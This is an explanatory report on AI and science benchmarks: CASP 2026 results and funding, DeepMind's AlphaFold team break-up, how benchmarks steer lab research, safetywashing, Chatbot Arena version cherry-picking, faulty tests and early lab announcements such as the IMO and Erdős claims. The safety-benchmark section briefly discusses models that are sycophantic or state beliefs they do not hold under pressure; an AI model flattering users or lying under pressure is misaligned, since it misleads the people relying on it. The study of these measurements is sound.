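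Choosing targets that AlphaFold 3 gets wrong also makes the contest's scores misleading. Suppose two equally good programs each fail on 20% of proteins, with no overlap. If a contest uses only proteins on which the first program fails, the first will score 0% and the second 100%. The distortion should be smaller in CASP, because its rule is less strict and many entrants use AlphaFold's software and share its weaknesses. But a group that beats AlphaFold 3 in 2026 may still be worse on ordinary proteins. For the same reason, lower scores than in 2024 wouldn't mean that methods had gotten worse.

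### The round presented in Rome

The results of the 2026 round came out around the time of the conference in Rome, which began on 30 November. According to Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026), a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places.

The team ranked first for single proteins, on both a combined score and overall accuracy. It was also the most accurate at predicting how many copies of each chain a complex contains. It ranked first for protein complexes overall and for immune complexes specifically, both in the opening stage and in the two stages combined. For complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA, it ranked first among the servers, though not necessarily among all entrants. It also took first places for estimating the accuracy of other groups' predictions.

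Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and chooses the most promising result. This fits the 2024 results, in which at least one group usually had a good answer but no group had the best answer every time. A system that can pick the best of many predictions can gain a lot without a better prediction method.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, got its information from the Tianjin centre and gives ranks without scores. A team could come first in immune complexes with predictions that are still too inaccurate to design a drug, so the ranks don't show whether anyone has moved past the plateau of 2024. The centre also had an incentive to mention the rankings it won and leave out the others. CASP puts all predictions and numerical results on its website, so readers can check such claims. The most informative comparison would be between the winners and AlphaFold 3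 on the same targets, allowing for how CASP chose those targets.

### Funding and independence

The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of the National Institutes of Health, had long paid for CASP. That funding lapsed in 2025, and Google DeepMind made a one-off gift to the contest. Similar contests have closed, including D3R, which tested predictions of how drug-like molecules bind to proteins.

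The gift creates a conflict of interest even if DeepMind asked for nothing in return. DeepMind has a stake in CASP's results even when it doesn't enter, because most entrants use some version of AlphaFold and the organisers compare them with AlphaFold 3. CASP's website also lists John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who helped create AlphaFold 2, on its scientific advisory board, although he announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. Several academics who have competed in CASP, including David Baker, are on the same board, so CASP regularly takes advice from people with a stake in the results.

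A sponsor would find it hard to change an individual score. The true structures come from dozens of laboratories (56 in 15 countries in 2024), and anyone can download the predictions and score them again. It would be easier to influence the choice of categories, since outsiders can't easily object when a test is left out. CASP's decisions for 2026 show no sign of such influence, as the organisers looked for targets that AlphaFold 3 gets wrong.

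A one-time gift gives DeepMind less power than an annual payment would, because DeepMind can't threaten to stop paying. But organisers who need money for the next round may still hope for another gift. CASP could reduce the problem by publishing the amount and terms of each donation and by finding several sponsors, preferably including some that don't make prediction software.

### DeepMind leaves the problem behind

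In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Over the previous year, most of the original authors had moved to other projects, including Google's Gemini models, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Some went to Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Jumper and Jonas Adler had joined a group trying to improve Google's coding models before they decided to go to Anthropic with a third member of the team, Alexander Pritzel.

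Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on AI for science, said the company had spent nine years on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, but that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind now also builds general systems on top of Gemini that help scientists and may eventually do some of their research.

Moult told Randolph that the break-up was "not surprising", because DeepMind had done what it set out to do. In 2020 he had said that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem of predicting protein structure. The public database and prediction server are still running, and researchers elsewhere have reproduced and extended much of the work. But Moult said that a "whole string" of related problems remained, such as how proteins change shape as they work.

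DeepMind assigned two of its leading protein researchers to a coding project while it was competing with OpenAI and Anthropic for customers. Finishing the protein structure task can't fully explain that decision. If DeepMind had only wanted a new scientific challenge, it could have given the team RNA or shape-changing proteins, which CASP had already identified as unsolved. The clear score that drew DeepMind to protein structure also gave it a natural point at which to stop, whether or not biologists had everything they needed.

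Early results from OpenAI give some support to the idea that general systems can take over specialised work. *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest general-purpose models performed about as well as specialised biology models, or better, on most of the protein tasks the company tried. They were clearly weaker at predicting a complete protein structure, the task AlphaFold mastered. OpenAI chose and ran the computational tests itself, so the results are much weaker evidence than a win at CASP would be.

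### Contests that copied the format

AIntibody applies CASP's approach to designing antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise viruses and other invaders. CASP's organisers can compare a prediction with an existing structure, but a newly designed antibody has no right answer to check against, so AIntibody's organisers had to make each one and test it in a laboratory.

The first contest used part of the virus that causes Covid-19. *Aureka Wins the Global Blinded AI Antibody Benchmark* (Aureka, 2026) reports that 29 organisations entered and that the organisers tested 511 antibodies under the same conditions. Entrants had 14 days for each task and saw no laboratory results until the contest closed. In the main task, each could submit up to ten designs for improving an existing antibody, which kept the laboratory work manageable. The organisers tested how tightly the designs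 bound to the virus and ran five more tests of whether the designs could become practical drugs.

Aureka, a biotechnology company, won the main task. Its best antibody had a binding measurement of 94.7 picomolar (lower means tighter binding), compared with 113 for the best antibody found by the usual laboratory methods. That lead is small, about 16%, and Aureka's press release doesn't give the margin of error. The company says it needed less than a week, compared with three months for the laboratory work. But its model relied on data from the first stage of that work, so the model replaced only the later stages. Aureka came third in the second task and ninth in the third.

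Another blind contest, on the data-science website Kaggle, asked entrants to submit code that predicts RNA structures. As in the 2024 CASP, deep learning methods were usually no better than traditional ones. Collecting code could also help with the two-year cycle that AlQuraishi complained about, because organisers can run the programs on each new structure as soon as a laboratory solves it.

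## How benchmarks steer research at AI labs and how scores mislead

CASP gave DeepMind a clear goal in biology, and the company moved its researchers to other work after reaching it. Benchmarks for language models affect research similarly but more often, because a lab can run many of them every day. The scores influence which papers conferences accept, which projects managers support and which models companies advertise.

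### How a score becomes a goal

A researcher who beats the best score on a well-known benchmark has a result that any reviewer can understand at once. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research based partly on interviews, Koch and Peterson (2024) report that top scores gradually replaced new theory as what a paper needed to get into a major machine-learning conference. A paper without a top score was at a serious disadvantage, though having one didn't guarantee acceptance.

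Managers like scores because they quickly show whether a team is making progress. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a lab usually finishes training with several versions of a model, each better at different things, and that a clear lead on a public leaderboard can settle which one the lab releases as the official version. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, a company that builds language models, so they know how labs make this choice.

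Benchmarks also give labs something to train on. A programming benchmark consists of problems and software that checks the answers, and a lab can use similar problems to train a model by trial and error. Finally, scores help sell the model, because a company can show customers a table in which its model comes first without revealing the methods that made it good.

AI labs tend to favor work they can score. Suppose a team can spend a month either raising its model's score on a programming benchmark by three points or teaching the model to tell users when it is unsure. The second project may help customers more, but if nobody agrees on how to test it, the team will have little evidence of progress to show its managers.

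Koch and Peterson give an example of what a simple score leaves out. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots a method's accuracy against the number of training examples. Most papers now have a table of final accuracies instead. A method that learns nearly as well as its rivals from a hundredth of the data would stand out on a learning curve but come last in the table.

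### ImageNet and the turn to deep learning

ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects in them, is the best-known case of a benchmark changing the direction of AI research. A yearly contest based on it ran from 2010 to 2017. Online workers had labelled about 1.3 million images, far more than academics had ever had.

When the contest began, neural networks were unpopular because they were slow and difficult to train. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered one called AlexNet, and its error rate was more than 10 percentage points lower than any rival's. Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet's design was almost the same as a 1989 network's. The team's main advance was to train it on graphics cards, which made it practical to use 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000.

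The contest made deep learning hard to dismiss. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without a striking result on a test that everyone understood.

Research on neural networks grew very rapidly from 2013. Research on other methods stayed at about the same level, so it became a much smaller part of the field. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, like a farm that grows a single crop, and they think benchmarks are partly responsible. If a paper needs a top score, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current top-scoring method. Neural networks also kept scoring higher as they grew, which favored the companies with the most data and computing power.

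Benchmarks can't fully explain why machine learning settled on deep learning, because the field had relied on them for two decades without settling on any one method. Koch and Peterson describe a series of approaches that were each popular for a time during those years. None performed much better than the others with the data and computers then available, and reviewers also cared about theory and simplicity. After 2012 deep learning did perform much better, and researchers would probably have moved towards it under any system of judging papers. We can't know whether some of the neglected methods would have become better in other ways, such as making decisions that are easier to explain, because few people went on developing them.

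### A few datasets from a few institutions

Koch, Denton and colleagues measured how many datasets researchers use in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021). They took tens of thousands of papers from Papers With Code, a website that catalogued machine-learning research, and grouped them by task, such as face recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one.

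Gini = average gap between two datasets / (2 × average use)

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly researchers use the datasets for a task. The median across tasks was 0.60 in 2020. Five datasets used 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times would have that Gini, since the average difference between any two is 24, the average use is 20, and the Gini is the first number divided by twice the second (24 / 40). After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the Gini rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020.

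Across all tasks, datasets from just 12 institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Researchers often used datasets made for other tasks. Only about 7.5% of image-generation papers tested their systems on a dataset made for image generation. Language researchers borrowed datasets from other tasks less often, and their concentration on a few datasets grew more slowly.

Some concentration helps researchers compare their methods. Few institutions can also afford to make large datasets, but those that can then influence what everyone else studies. Four of the eight leading datasets for face recognition had no funders other than companies, the US military or the Chinese government. Microsoft later withdrew one of the four, MS-Celeb-1M, after a controversy over privacy.

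These figures are from before chatbots became popular. Labs now test a single model on dozens of benchmarks covering many tasks, so the concentration may have changed a lot since 2020.

Using more benchmarks doesn't solve everything, because someone still has to decide which ones count. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found in *The Benchmark Lottery* that just choosing different tasks could significantly change how methods ranked. They all worked at Google or DeepMind, which had done well under the existing system.

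An invented example shows how leaving out one task can change which method wins a benchmark. Method A scores 80 in translation, 78 in summarising, 60 in arithmetic and 62 in programming. Method B scores 70, 72, 70 and 70. B has the higher average, 70.5 against 70. If the benchmark's designers had left out programming, A would have won by two points, and other researchers might have spent the next few years improving A.

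Luck in training can also affect scores. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging papers by their ideas, cites evidence that random variation between training runs can be larger than the improvements researchers report.

### How benchmarks compare with people's jobs

Many labs now want to build agents that can do office work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the jobs Americans do. They used an AI model to match a sample of the tasks to a US government database of occupations. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

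Most of the effort went into computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. The next table shows three other fields where people work mostly on computers but which the benchmarks barely cover.

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks also concentrate on a few skills, especially finding information and using computers. Very few of their tasks involve dealing with other people, although most jobs do.

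Wang and colleagues blame "methodological convenience" for the focus on programming. A benchmark designer can check a program by running it, but it may take years to find out whether a manager made a good decision. There are also better reasons to focus on programming, since software is useful in almost every other field and programming helps labs with their own research.

The counts don't measure how much labs spend on each kind of work. A benchmark with few tasks may have more influence than one with thousands. OpenAI's GDPval has only 220 tasks but ties with one other benchmark for covering the most kinds of work. SWE-bench, one of the most influential programming benchmarks, has 2,294 tasks and covers about a quarter as many kinds of work as GDPval.

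Several recent benchmarks use tasks from real jobs, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents complete freelance projects. *JobBench* (2026) objects that these benchmarks choose work mainly for its economic value, which directs attention towards replacing workers. A lab that aimed instead at the chores people most want to hand over might build a different product with the same technology.

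### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure ability

A lab can also make its model look safer just by making it more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this could happen. They gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general ability, based on 12 ordinary tests such as MMLU, and checked whether the more capable models also did better on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the ability and safety rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

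| Benchmark | What researchers use it to test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Ways to supervise models that know more than their supervisors | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally | 33.2% |
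| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The general score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 ordinary tests, so a typical test would correlate with it at about 84% (the square root of 0.708). By this measure, ETHICS and TruthfulQA hardly differ from ordinary tests of ability. A lab could train a larger model, report a higher score on TruthfulQA and present that as progress on honesty.

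The choice of metric can have the same effect. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways on the same questions. Root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5%, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A lab that reports only an improved Brier score may have a more accurate model that is no better at judging its own reliability.

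Designers can't always prevent this kind of misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose answers are clear from the text, so that researchers can compare them with the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported scores on the clear questions as a measure of safety. Those scores had a 76.8% correlation with general ability.

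A safety benchmark whose scores correlate highly with general capability can still measure a real danger, such as bad medical advice. A more capable model may give better advice, but the lab would probably have made that improvement anyway, so the score is poor evidence that it is investing in safety. The sycophancy result is more useful to a safety researcher because it suggests that making models larger won't solve the problem and may make it worse.

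The smaller correlations are also uncertain, because with only 26 models, chance could easily produce a correlation of 20% or 30% between unrelated scores. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and labs that have since trained their models to be less sycophantic may have changed the pattern.

Ren and several of the same colleagues tried to separate honesty from ability in a 2025 benchmark called MASK. They first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. A model that states a false belief is therefore wrong but not dishonest. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, a difference that TruthfulQA couldn't show.

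### Why researchers still need benchmarks

Without benchmarks, researchers would have to rely more on reputation and argument, which have often served them badly. In 1987 DARPA ran a contest between two speech-recognition programs. Carnegie Mellon University's program was built from rules about language. The program from the company BBN used statistics, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". BBN's program won narrowly that year and easily the next. Koch and Peterson note that the metric was crude, since it counted every word as equally important, but it settled the dispute between the two approaches, which years of debate had not done.

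Benchmarks also let outsiders compete. A large institution can pay to collect and label the data, and a small team can then use it for free, as the AlexNet team did. That advantage has shrunk now that the best models cost so much to train. But outsiders can still test a company's model, and a company that claims to have the best model will look foolish if it does badly in those tests.

Machine-learning researchers put their test data on the internet, although the usual advice is to lock it away. This caused less trouble than statisticians would have predicted. Benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

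Organisers can also correct a benchmark's influence on research by changing what it tests, as CASP's organisers did when they moved on to harder molecules. The worst effects come from scores that people misread or that labs report selectively.

### The best of many scores

A score always includes some luck. If a lab tests many versions of a model and reports only the highest score, good luck will usually have raised that score.

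Suppose a lab tests 27 versions of a model, each with a true score of 1,200. If each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, about two-thirds of the scores will fall between 1,190 and 1,210, but the highest will be about 1,220 on average.

average overstatement = standard error × m(n)

Here n is the number of versions, and m(n) is the average highest value among n random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For n = 27, m(n) is about 2.0.

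| Equally good versions tested | Average overstatement with a standard error of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Most of the gain from picking the highest-scoring version comes from the first few versions tested. The lab can reduce this gain by retesting the winner and reporting only the new result, since the winner is no more likely than any other version to get a lucky score on the retest.

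### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from a real case. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs it, turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by d points should win a share of their contests equal to:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of the time. Users would hardly notice that difference, but it can move a model several places up the ranking.

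Singh and colleagues studied two million of these contests. They found that LMArena let companies test unreleased models under false names, see the scores and withdraw the models. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10, and academic labs tested none. A version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation then reached second place, but it was not the version people could download.

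Singh's team also showed how much luck can affect a score. They secretly submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them.

LMArena answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the two scores gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, since each margin was about 20 points. But it also supports the criticism, because if identical models can differ by 17 points through chance, a company that tests several versions can choose the one that happened to score highest.

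The two sides disagreed most about the size of this advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent results: a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily and that this choice determined the result. LMArena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes.

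A rough calculation supports LMArena's objection to the figure of 100. Against evenly matched opponents, about 1,200 votes per version give a standard error of 10 points, so picking the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would add about 20 points. With 3,000 votes each, it would add about 13. Either gain could change a close ranking. If the versions differ in quality, the company gains more by choosing among them, but part of that gain is a real improvement.

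According to The Decoder, LMArena said that if testing on its website helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". That may be true for a company that wants a pleasant chatbot. But people who vote after a short conversation may prefer a confident, friendly answer to a correct one, and a high score doesn't show that a model is good at tasks such as accounting.

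LMArena's first reply, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted, was that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. This prevents a company from advertising the score of a version it hasn't released. It doesn't remove the effect of luck, because the company can release whichever version scored highest.

New votes reduce the effect. If the luckiest of 27 versions had 1,200 votes before its release and gets 2,000 more afterwards, its average overstatement falls from 20 points to about 7.5 when LMArena counts all the votes. It would fall to zero if LMArena counted only the new ones.

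Singh and colleagues also accused LMArena of having an unstated policy that favoured large companies. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as LMArena had room for. But it promised to state explicitly that companies could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made this clear. Neither side was neutral. Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

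Companies get training data from Chatbot Arena as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9% between them. The team also trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. The version with 70% Arena data in its training mixture had a win rate of 49.9% on a related test called ArenaHard, compared with 23.5% for the version with none, but it did little better on other tasks. The result shows that a lab can train for a particular style of question without making its model much better at anything else. It doesn't show how much a model would gain on Chatbot Arena itself because, as LMArena pointed out, ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

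The September 2025 version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* adopts some of the critics' suggestions. When a score comes from votes cast before the model's release, LMArena now marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly retired 205 of 243 models. It still doesn't publish the scores of versions that companies withdraw, or set a fixed limit on how many versions they can test. Readers therefore can't work out how much of a new model's first score is likely due to luck.

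### Faulty tests, different software and an interested sponsor

Even a score that nobody has cherry-picked can mislead if the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software projects and runs tests to see whether its solutions work. OpenAI helped create it by having programmers check the problems. In February 2026 the company reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that would reject some correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

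The figure of 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which it had picked as the most likely to be faulty. Still, about 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that scores above 84% must have passed some of them. It may have happened to write the solution the test required, or remembered it. At that level, a higher score no longer clearly means better programming, and OpenAI stopped using the benchmark to measure progress.

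A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on its harness, the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules a system has to work out by playing. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers.

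Both scores are genuine. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing GPT-6 Astra with another company's model, because the other model will have had the same harness. The 99.9% score might matter more to a customer who plans to use OpenAI's software. Comparing OpenAI's 99.9% with a rival's score on the standard harness would be a mistake, as would treating the 37-point difference as progress over time.

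Readers also need to know who funded a benchmark. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with secret answers, in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, whereas earlier models had solved fewer than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

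No one has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. Its researchers could still have gained an advantage without training on the problems, for example by learning which kinds of mathematics to train their models on. Epoch withheld 50 problems from OpenAI to check for this, but such a small set can reveal only a large advantage. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

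The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, compared with the roughly 25% that OpenAI had reported. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's score was dishonest, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model and probably more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But customers who had seen OpenAI's score could not buy a model that achieved it under Epoch's conditions.

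### Questions to ask about a reported score

1. Is this the model people can use? A company may have tested a version with different training, more computing power or fewer safety restrictions.

2. What harness, tools and budget did the model have, and did its rivals have the same?

3. How many versions did the lab test, and how many times did it run each one? If it reports only the best result, look for a repeat of the test on the winner alone.

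4. Is the lead larger than chance would produce? For a test with n questions and a score of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that gets 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a lead of one point means very little.

5. Could the model have seen the questions? New questions are the best protection.

6. Who wrote the questions, paid for them and ran the test? An interested sponsor doesn't make a score false, but it is a good reason to wait for someone else to repeat the test.

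7. Has anyone checked the answer key? This matters most near the top of the scale, where a few faulty questions can decide the ranking.

8. Would any more capable model have scored higher? If so, a good result on a safety benchmark may say little about the lab's work on safety.

9. Which scores are missing? A lab chooses which benchmarks to put in its announcement, so compare the list with the one it used for its previous model. If a benchmark has disappeared, the lab may have stopped trusting it, or the new model may have done badly.

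## How outsiders receive a lab's claims and what that rewards

When a lab announces a result, journalists and investors usually react within hours. Specialists need days or weeks to examine the evidence, and peer reviewers need months. Most of the publicity therefore comes before anyone outside the lab has checked the claim.

### Why labs announce early

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an enzyme system that might lead to a new gene-editing tool. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly afterwards, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anyone who sold on the first day did so before a biologist came forward that weekend to say his team already knew about the system.

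Peer review can take so long that a result is out of date by the time it is published. Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024 that its system AlphaProof, working with a second system, had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *Nature* published the method on 12 November 2025 (Nature Asia, 2025). By then a newer Google model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. DeepMind may have caused some of the delay, since a lab decides when to submit a paper.

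A lab might announce a result before checking it because a rival could announce first. In an invented example, the lab is 90% sure of its result. Announcing today would gain it 10 points of publicity, but it would lose 20 if it had to make a public correction, so the expected value is 8 (10 − 0.1 × 20). A week of checking would catch any mistake, but there is an even chance that a rival will announce something similar in that time and halve the publicity, which lowers the average to 7.5. Since the lab would then announce only if the result held up, waiting has a lower expected value of 6.75 (0.9 × 7.5).

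The lab would do better to wait if a correction took away more than 32.5 points. It would also do better if its rivals agreed to wait, because waiting would then be worth 9 points. A correction does the lab little harm when fewer people read it than read the original claim.

Simple claims get more attention than careful ones. A headline has room for "gold medal" but not for a description of the test conditions.

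| Claim | What the lab released | Who checked it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2025: gold-medal score at the Olympiad | The proofs, but little about the system | Three former medallists, then readers online | The score stood |
| Google DeepMind, July 2025: the same score | The proofs and a short description of the system | Olympiad coordinators, then readers online | The score stood |
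| OpenAI staff, October 2025: ten unsolved Erdős problems solved | Posts on X | The mathematician who lists the problems | Staff admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts |
| Anthropic, September 2026: new enzyme system | A report, without the exact prompts | Outside biologists | A researcher in Copenhagen disputed the credit |
| OpenAI, October 2026: hundreds of open problems solved | 722 manuscripts, many with machine-checked proofs | Proof-checking software and mathematicians | OpenAI withdrew 3 manuscripts and revised 14 |

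### Two gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which high-school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a general-purpose language model had scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Of the 630 students, 67 won gold, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

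OpenAI announced its score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad on Saturday 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony. It said that three former medallists had graded each proof independently and then agreed on the marks (statement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, 2025). Google DeepMind waited until Monday to announce its score. Its model was among the first whose answers Olympiad coordinators graded by the same criteria as the students', according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

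The two labs gave different accounts of what the organisers wanted. Willison quotes Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that the Olympiad's board had originally asked all labs to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* gives a third account, in which the companies working with the organisers had agreed on 16 July to wait until at least 28 July. OpenAI wasn't working with them, so it may not have known about this agreement. Hassabis said Google had permission to announce when it did.

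If that account is right, the companies had an agreement like the one that makes checking worthwhile in the invented example, but it failed because one competitor wasn't part of it. A commentator on X who wrote "Miss the moment, lose the narrative" thought Google had been foolish to wait.

People who had graded the students' work were unhappy with the companies. In *IMO 2025*, one grader, sragavan99 (2025), complained that an AI company had announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At dinner that evening, employees of another company brought laptops to the graders and asked them to mark its model's solutions on the spot. sragavan99 called any claim of official grading a misrepresentation at best. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that in normal grading, coordinators use confidential marking schemes, hear from the teams' leaders, and confer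 with each other to keep the marks consistent.

That criticism doesn't show that the scores were wrong. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score, and both labs posted their proofs publicly. In a discussion on a forum for users of the proof language Lean, another member linked to OpenAI's proofs less than an hour after the first post (Jiang, 2025, *openai claiming gold medal results*). Several people who read proofs from both companies thought they were valid, though OpenAI's were harder to follow.

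It was much less clear how well the scores measured the models' ability. Terence Tao pointed out that students would also do far better if they had days for each problem, if their team leader gave them hints, or if six of them tried each problem and the leader submitted only the best answer. He refused to comment on any self-reported score whose method the company hadn't disclosed before the contest.

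Multiple attempts can greatly improve a model's results. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of five problems. With one attempt at each, it solves all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). With eight attempts at each, it solves all five about 98% of the time, provided it can recognise a correct proof. Google disclosed that its model could explore and combine several solutions at once, and that it had received general hints and a collection of good solutions to other problems. But Marcus complained in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold* that neither lab had given substantial information about how it designed and trained its system. Dolinar said the organisers couldn't validate the companies' methods, computing power or claims about human involvement.

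Outsiders soon showed how much the test conditions mattered. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes software that makes a model check and improve its own proofs. With it, publicly available models, including Grok 4, solved five of the six problems. Grok 4 had scored only 11.9% in an ordinary test. Within three weeks of the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* found that the labs' models had mostly solved straightforward problems in straightforward ways. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which needed the most creativity.

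After AlphaFold first won CASP, academics argued about their futures but had little reason to doubt the score, because CASP had set the conditions. In 2026 the Olympiad moved towards setting conditions for AI companies too. GMA News reports that companies got the problems only after the students had finished, had to answer by a deadline, and sent their solutions to the organisers for grading. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company that entered, said the rules prohibited human help. Its model and one from Huawei got perfect scores, which only seven of 666 students managed.

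Even with better rules, the press mixed up different kinds of evidence. An investor reported that four other models, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, had also got perfect scores. He had organised that test himself, and AI agents based on Claude had graded it. Much of the international press treated all six scores as equivalent, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026).

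### Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, quickly objected that this was a bad misrepresentation. He lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

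The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Hassabis called the episode embarrassing. The researchers admitted their mistake and deleted most of the posts. Bloom could correct them quickly because he kept the list they were citing. A claim about a subject with less thorough records might have gone uncorrected for months.

GPT-5's search was still useful, because mathematicians often describe the same problem in different terms, which makes old solutions hard to find. Tao thinks searching the literature is one of the best immediate uses of AI in mathematics. But a claim that GPT-5 had found ten old papers would have attracted far less attention. "Found solutions" was accurate in the sense of locating published ones, but most readers understood it to mean that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself.

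The reaction was very different when an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 2026, this time with a new proof that experts could read. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) quotes Princeton mathematician Noga Alon calling it a "spectacular solution".

### Who discovered the enzymes?

Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a database of DNA for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours. One found that some viruses that infect bacteria have a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual version of the enzyme. Anthropic named the system ART. The pattern resembles the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes, but nobody has shown that ART can edit anything.

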